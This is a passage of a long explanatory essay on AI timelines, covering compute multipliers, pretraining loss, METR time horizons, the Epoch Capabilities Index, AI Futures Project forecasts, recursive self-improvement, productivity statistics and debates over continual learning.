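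Such gains can be large in small projects. In a public contest to train a simple language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* counts 82 improvements, which together made the training 33 times faster. Many of these improvements may not work on the largest models, so the contest is only an illustration.

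AI companies describe these gains as compute multipliers. Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, told investors that a multiplier of four means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. Anthropic's slides for its stock market listing included a graph of its multiplier since July 2024, which curved upward on a scale where a straight line would already mean exponential growth. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, took it as a sign that progress in algorithms is speeding up. But Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reported that the vertical axis had no numbers and that a footnote described the points as approximate and purely illustrative, so the graph is weak evidence on its own.

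### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI later proposed the Direct Approach, a method that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. It uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and loss falls as the model gives more probability to the token that comes next.

If a judge has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a document, each token provides less evidence the better the model predicts human writing. For an ideal judge, the average evidence per token equals the gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. If the gap is 0.01, the judge needs about 300 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1. If it is 0.0001, the judge needs 30,000, which is longer than most scientific papers.

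A model that can write whole papers that nobody can tell from a scientist's should be able to do much of a scientist's thinking. The compute needed to make the gap between the model's writing and a scientist's that small is therefore a rough upper limit on the compute needed to automate the work. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the gap by 30%, shrinking it from 0.01 to 0.0001 would take about 13 such increases.

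The answer is an upper limit because AI could do useful research long before its writing became indistinguishable from a human's. It is also imprecise because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, and a small error in estimating it has a large effect on the answer when a model's loss is already close to it.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Companies rarely published the loss of their best models until November 2026, when OpenAI released figures for its models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives each model's loss on part of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data.

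GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI found that its models became capable of major work in mathematics and cybersecurity once their loss fell below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects more such abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but nobody has been able to predict which ability will appear at which loss.

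Writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one. Steady growth in compute would normally slow the decline, because each tenfold increase removes less loss than the one before.

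The new line covers less than a year, though, and OpenAI may have been making up for lost time. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) noted that the company had struggled to scale pretraining for two years, and that its president had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On that reading, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computers it already had. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 took about four years, an average of 0.06 a year, which is much faster than the old line but less than half as fast as the new one.

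OpenAI gives a fairly similar explanation, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. But it adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, and that many pretraining advances could conceivably follow in quick succession as soon as 2027. If that happens, the catch-up explanation will fail, because automated research, unlike a backlog, may not run out.

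The measure has other weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on the newsletter thezvi, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which may affect comparisons. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement, though the newsletter's writer doubts it. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for one of its own models on the same test, close to the results of OpenAI's models from earlier in 2026.

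A more basic problem is that loss leaves out much of what has improved. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but IT之家 gives their scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but its score of 137 was below o3's.

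The fast fall in loss in 2026 shows that pretraining still had room to improve, which some people had begun to doubt. It does not show that abilities are growing seven times faster, just as the slow fall from 2023 to 2025 did not mean that AI was progressing slowly.

### Power, chips, data and money

Effective compute cannot grow tenfold a year for long, because a large part of that growth comes from building more and bigger data centers. Suppose the largest training run of 2026 costs $1 billion, the compute used in the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year, and hardware gets cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed. The cost of the largest run then rises 2.7-fold a year, reaching about $150 billion in 2031 and passing $300 billion, roughly 1% of American GDP, before the end of 2032. Longer training runs would delay this a little.

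Electricity and chip supplies limit the growth of training runs at about the same time. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production among the main constraints. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 onward would bring training runs to about 10^29 operations in 2030. The recent pace could therefore continue for several more years, but it would be hard to sustain through the 2030s because power stations and chip factories take years to build.

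Data seemed a tighter limit in 2022. A commenter on Cotra's update cited an estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available for training, while her median transformative model needed 22 trillion data points. New research had also shown that training data should grow in proportion to model size, whereas she had assumed that a model ten times bigger needed only about six times as much data. Another commenter replied that researchers had hardly tried to use less data because they had never needed to, and predicted that the shortage would seem less important by 2025. The gains since then from reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts at problems, suggest the second commenter was right.

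Investors could also lose patience. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter in October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, linked the selling to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

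A fall in share prices affects timelines only if it reduces spending, and a short interruption would have little effect. If companies froze their spending on training for a year while algorithms and hardware kept improving, they would miss one year's 2.7-fold increase in spending. At recent rates, effective compute grows by that factor in about five months. A long slump would cause a longer delay because companies would also run fewer experiments, which would slow improvements in algorithms.

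### Deliberate pauses

Some developers now say they want to go more slowly. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, he announced that Anthropic would wait until January to begin pretraining its next model, at least six weeks later than it had planned. The company also will not use any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable during the first 14 days after training it.

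The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors don't have to wait. Outsiders can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, only Anthropic knows the original date and will decide when it is ready to start.

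In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave the group's own view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more hopeful view of the United States acting alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and argues that they would slow down somewhat if they had fewer new American models to learn from. It also notes that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a developer that gives up part of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, for instance, a developer that loses half of its compute falls behind by less than four months.

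The same arithmetic means that a single cut in compute would barely change a forecast for this century, and governments would have to hold down growth in compute for decades to change it much. A commenter on Cotra's update thought this more likely than most forecasters assume, since governments already restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and chip factories are too large and expensive to hide. Cotra's model excluded any such intervention, so its dates apply only if nobody stops the research.

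If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2035, a 20-year halt would delay it to 2055, when most people who are now 30 should still be alive. The halt would have to last almost 40 years to delay it past the average lifespan of people who are now 30.

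## Trends in measured abilities

A forecast based on compute depends on a guess about how much compute is enough. Another approach is to measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, doubted in 2021 that this would work. He wrote that AI does not move steadily from passing a fourth-grade science exam to passing a fifth-grade one, and on to doctorates and Nobel-quality research. Computers beat the best chess players in 1997, long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats in photographs. AI researchers he knew disagreed about whether the same result was huge or minor. He saw no way to label the vertical axis on a chart of AI progress that experts would not fiercely dispute.

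He also imagined AI learning to do anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten seconds, and so on. He thought forecasting from this could also be confusing, but many forecasters now use a similar measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on a set of tasks. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. Each model then attempts every task six times, and software scores most of the results. Finally, METR fits a curve showing how the model's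 chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.58, so the curve gives the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 28% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

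A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among five-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many workers could divide them up.

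### From one hour to 27

The first version of GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. The table shows estimated horizons since March 2025. The first four estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which recalculated older results on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | First METR estimate | 50% horizon, hours | 95% range, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
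| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By November, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

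Models are reliable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon but was reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about eleven times its 80% horizon. The gap seems to have been smaller for Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at 99%, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate.

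### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one organization's choice of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combines many organizations' tests instead. A single test is useful for only a few years, because early models all score close to zero and later ones all score close to 100%. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the numbers that best fit the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

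In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, according to its newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, so the two measures roughly agree.

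They may agree partly because both depend heavily on the kinds of work that AI companies train their models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three measures, including the index, but all three lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, a machine learning test that models took without outside tools, showed no speed-up, though Epoch had too little early data to be sure.

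*General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that there is still no good vertical axis for plotting AI ability. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody can show that going from a time horizon of one hour to two is the same improvement as going from 100 hours to 200. This is a fair objection to statements like "AI is improving exponentially," but a forecast doesn't need a scale with equal units. Karnofsky compared his method to watching water warm from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit and predicting that it will boil at 212. The time horizon can be used to track progress in some kinds of work, but nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to transformative AI.

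### How far the trend would have to go

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Reaching them from 27 hours takes 2.6 and 6.2 doublings. Counting from November 2026, a steady trend would give these dates:

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7.2 months | June 2028 | August 2030 |

These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is between a quarter and an eleventh as long as the 50% horizon, 80% success comes 7 to 12 months later at the faster pace and 14 to 25 months later at the slower one.

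The exact pace makes little difference to a claim about lifetimes. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours of work, which is 11.5 doublings from a horizon of 27 hours. Even if every doubling took two years, models would reach that length by the end of 2049. The trend could still be a poor guide if it nearly stopped, or if even a very long horizon on these tasks were not enough to transform the world.

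METR gives several reasons why an AI with a long horizon would not automate all jobs. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to a project, who work more slowly than colleagues who know it well. Its tasks come mostly from computing and have exact instructions and clear scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. A one-year horizon on METR's tasks would therefore not guarantee PASTA, which includes deciding what to study and running physical experiments.

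The required horizon could be lower, because much long work consists of shorter pieces. AI with a one-month horizon might get through years of research if it could divide the work well. The requirement could also be higher, because it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. And since people can work on projects of any length, an AI system that matched them at everything would have an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always stays finite, so reaching that target would require each doubling to come sooner than the last. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite within three years.

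### Objections to the measure

The most serious objection is that METR chose tasks that software can score. Reinforcement learning works best on exactly such tasks, so a model's progress on them may overstate its progress elsewhere. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking. The choice of tasks can make a large difference. METR reported in April 2026 that models tested on MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks, could already do some that take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. METR suggested that models might have done so much better there than on its usual tasks because MirrorCode's specifications are exact, or because the models had trained on similar tasks.

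METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If growth is equally fast everywhere, these gaps only cause delays. A field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the current pace. The gaps are a much stronger objection to extrapolating from software if growth is slower in fields where answers are hard to check.

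METR's November update tested this with tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But models are improving. METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, so there is no doubling time to extrapolate.

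Real work is also harder than METR's tasks. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 to 41 times shorter than the index and METR's trend would suggest. He thinks the gap is growing. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows fast progress on longer tasks. Agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October. At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time seems to be improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

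Companies could also have trained their models for METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could improve its models' scores by training on those topics, even by accident. METR has since added tasks, and the trend continued, which makes it unlikely that models had simply learned particular answers. Training on the same general kind of work is harder to rule out. It makes models better at that work but makes their scores less informative about their other abilities.

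Long tasks are scarce because timing people on them is expensive. The 2026 set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Replacing the old set with the new one shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

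METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said the enlarged set was already close to its limit, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks raised that limit, but the title of the November update still describes abilities as "getting harder to measure." The 27-hour figure is therefore rough. If the true horizon were half as long, the dates in the table would move by only one doubling time.

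Finally, growth may slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their compute, and that share can't keep multiplying once it is large. The post estimated growth at about tenfold a year, and the November update found the same pace, so growth had not slowed by then. METR says it has seen no sign of the curve leveling off, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. The limits on money, power and chips discussed in the last section are a better reason to expect slower growth in the 2030s.

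### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then takes control of its own development during 2027. The group's later forecasting model starts from the growth of effective compute. The forecasters use the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to reach certain milestones. They also assume that AI speeds up research as it improves, which makes effective compute grow faster.

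The first milestone, the automated coder, arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last is an AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI.

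In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. Its updates in 2026 have moved them earlier. These are two of the authors' median dates for the automated coder:

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

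In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. They switched to METR's new set of tasks and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

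That last revision alone removes 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, it accounts for about six of the 18 months by which his date moved. So perhaps a third of the change came from a new opinion about what is required, and the rest from measurements and how he read them.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were dissatisfied with this method. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. This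 target is easier to reason about than an unknown horizon, but the starting point depends largely on employees' opinions of their own productivity.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree most about how long the wait could be. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030. Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive by October 2070, only a few years before the average 30-year-old of today dies. Both forecasters assumed that companies would move as fast as technically possible.

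### AI research that speeds itself up

These dates depend heavily on a feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research, which produces still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop would keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Automating the research would not be enough, because ideas also get harder to find.

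In most industries, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the yearly amount of improvement by much less than 1%. AI adds another effect, because more efficient algorithms produce better models, which help to find more algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects of a 1% gain add up to more than 1%. For example, if earlier discoveries contribute 0.4%, progress gradually fades when better models contribute 0.5% but speeds up when they contribute 0.7%.

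Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents launched, each point has raised it by about 9%, so the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. If the index rises 14 points in a year, a gain of 9% per point multiplies research productivity by 3.3, and a gain of 15% multiplies it by 7.

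*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen once AI does all AI research. The analysis uses a quantity called r, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. After full automation, doubling efficiency also doubles the workforce, so each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1. Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would make each doubling 11% to 28% shorter than the one before. If nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

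A shortage of compute for experiments is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that such an explosion can't happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but could if small experiments are enough. They regard the evidence as mixed, even though their group includes senior people from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time.

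A 2026 METR experiment suggests that AI models have more modest abilities when they do research on their own. It used the fast-training contest described in the last section, where METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. Six AI models each got up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas to be usable, but many of them were not very original. However, the volunteers had already found 78 improvements by then, and newer models have come out since.

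The effect looks larger inside Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. This is compatible with the finding that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, since AI can speed up progress while companies also keep adding compute.

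METR cautions that the index favors tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

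The assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

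Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of that size by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched it, which gave a median date of February 2027. This is a reasonable update if the model is sound, but a result this surprising is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations may be a poor guide. They have no firm explanation for the miss. Simpler extrapolations that don't rely on those simulations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These extrapolations depend on a short record, and several also depend on one company's reports about itself.

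The forecasting company FutureSearch co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027* but expected automated coding to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) argued that companies would put commercial products ahead of using AI for their own research, which only Anthropic was then concentrating on heavily. This argument is weaker now that the median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day. The article gave more weight to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who said the obstacle to useful agents was "actually making it work" and expected that to take about a decade.

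A three-year wait from April 2025 would end in 2034 if it took three times as long, and Karpathy's decade ends in 2035. Most people alive today should live to see either date. Whether transformative AI arrives in their lifetimes therefore depends much less on the disagreement about coding than on whether AI's progress in coding will extend to the judgment and physical experiments that the rest of science requires.

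## What AI does in real work

AI models now score so highly on many tests that researchers struggle to write harder ones, but their effect on the whole economy is hard to find. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is an ordinary rate of growth, and it should be much higher if AI could already do most office work and firms were using it that way.

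### Productivity and adoption

US productivity growth slowed in 2025 while AI improved. It fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3%, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish newspaper report. Growth reached an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures are volatile and the government often revises them. The release that gave this figure also raised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

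A longer comparison looks better for AI. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Over almost seven years, the difference adds up to nearly 5% more output per hour. AI can explain only part of this, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released and the slower one includes the 2008 financial crisis.

There is no sign of mass replacement of workers either. Total hours worked rose slightly over the year, and layoffs in September were about the same as before, at 1.6 million. But workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That would happen if machines were replacing people, but also if profits rose for other reasons.

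One reason for the small effect is that few people use AI heavily at work. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, a skeptical opinion column, cites a global workforce survey by the accounting firm PwC in which only 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. If daily use made those 14% of workers 20% more productive, total output per hour would rise by 2.8%, or less than one percentage point a year if spread over three years. Productivity growth has varied by more than that since 2024, so such a gain would be hard to detect.

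AI use may be low because AI can't yet do what most jobs require, in which case transformative AI may be further off than the test scores suggest. Or perhaps AI can do the work and firms have been slow to reorganize around it. In that case, the technology could arrive as soon as the scores suggest and still take many years to change the economy.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), argued in June 2025 that the main obstacle to using AI at large companies was that models don't get better at a job with practice, rather than that the companies were too stodgy to use them. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. Models should be good at these tasks, which are short and involve only text, but he rated the results five out of ten. He still hired people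 for this work because they improved as they did it.

The reason lies in a neural network's parameters, also called weights, which store what it knows. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore train a model in large stages before releasing it, and a user's feedback in conversation does not change the weights. The human brain seems to avoid this problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex learns slowly.

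Patel compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. Models pick up a user's preferences during a session but lose them when it ends. Some coding tools summarize a long session so that the model can continue, but Patel found that the model would often undo an improvement afterward because the summary left out the reason for it.

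Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stalled, AI would automate white-collar work within about five years, because companies could collect training data for each job. Patel thought this would automate many tasks but few whole jobs.

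His dates were nevertheless early. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected AI's value to jump suddenly at that point, because copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that people may learn on the job much as models learn through reinforcement learning, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought some extra training on Patel's own examples would probably fix the podcast tasks, but that models faced other obstacles in most useful work. For instance,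 models at the time could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task, mainly because they became confused.

Another reply is that models may not need to change their weights to learn a job. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this view, which Patel attributes to optimists about the AI companies' approach. New employees often take six months to become productive. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window, the text it can consult while working, it might learn the job without further training. This would avoid catastrophic forgetting, but the model would still have to learn as much from those six months as a person does.

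Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That does not seem to have happened. In late November, Patel still argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

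But he has since moved his forecast earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, because AI research gives quick, checkable feedback. Automated research would then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

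A co-author of *AI 2027* had made almost the same argument in reply to the original post. He and Patel roughly agreed about when AI could do taxes, but he expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because AI that could program better than people would speed up the search for a way to do it. Patel's change of view therefore doesn't affect his observation about today's models. He gave up the assumption that people would have to find the solution at a human pace.

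### Erdil's case for longer timelines

The AI researcher Ege Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. In 2023, his median estimate of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was about 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. He thought models lacked several important abilities that more computing power would not supply, such as learning from little experience and applying old skills in very unfamiliar settings. He also expected many ordinary engineering problems to slow progress.

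An example with invented numbers shows why missing abilities could delay full automation so much. Suppose a job requires five abilities that AI lacks, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2035. The chance that all five arrive by then is about 3%. But if a single advance would supply all five, and it has a 50% chance of arriving by then, the chance is 50%. Much of the disagreement is about whether the missing abilities will arrive one at a time or together, and automated AI research is the most obvious way they could arrive together.

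In 2023, Erdil agreed with Kokotajlo that he would move substantially toward shorter timelines if, in 2025, a model trained on other kinds of video games became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Kokotajlo also proposed a bet on when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need to build and run his experiments. He thought this would probably happen within four years, and he understood Erdil to think it would probably take more than 15. Three years later, some staff at leading AI companies leave all their coding to AI, which strongly favors Kokotajlo's forecast.

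Erdil has since moved his dates much earlier. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which introduces a November conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, by next year.

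Erdil's old median forecast for full automation, around 2063, was already about a decade before the average 30-year-old of today will die. Under his new median, today's 30-year-olds would be 44 when it happens. His argument that full automation will take decades is a serious objection to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, but he now expects it well within most people's lifetimes.

### AI as normal technology

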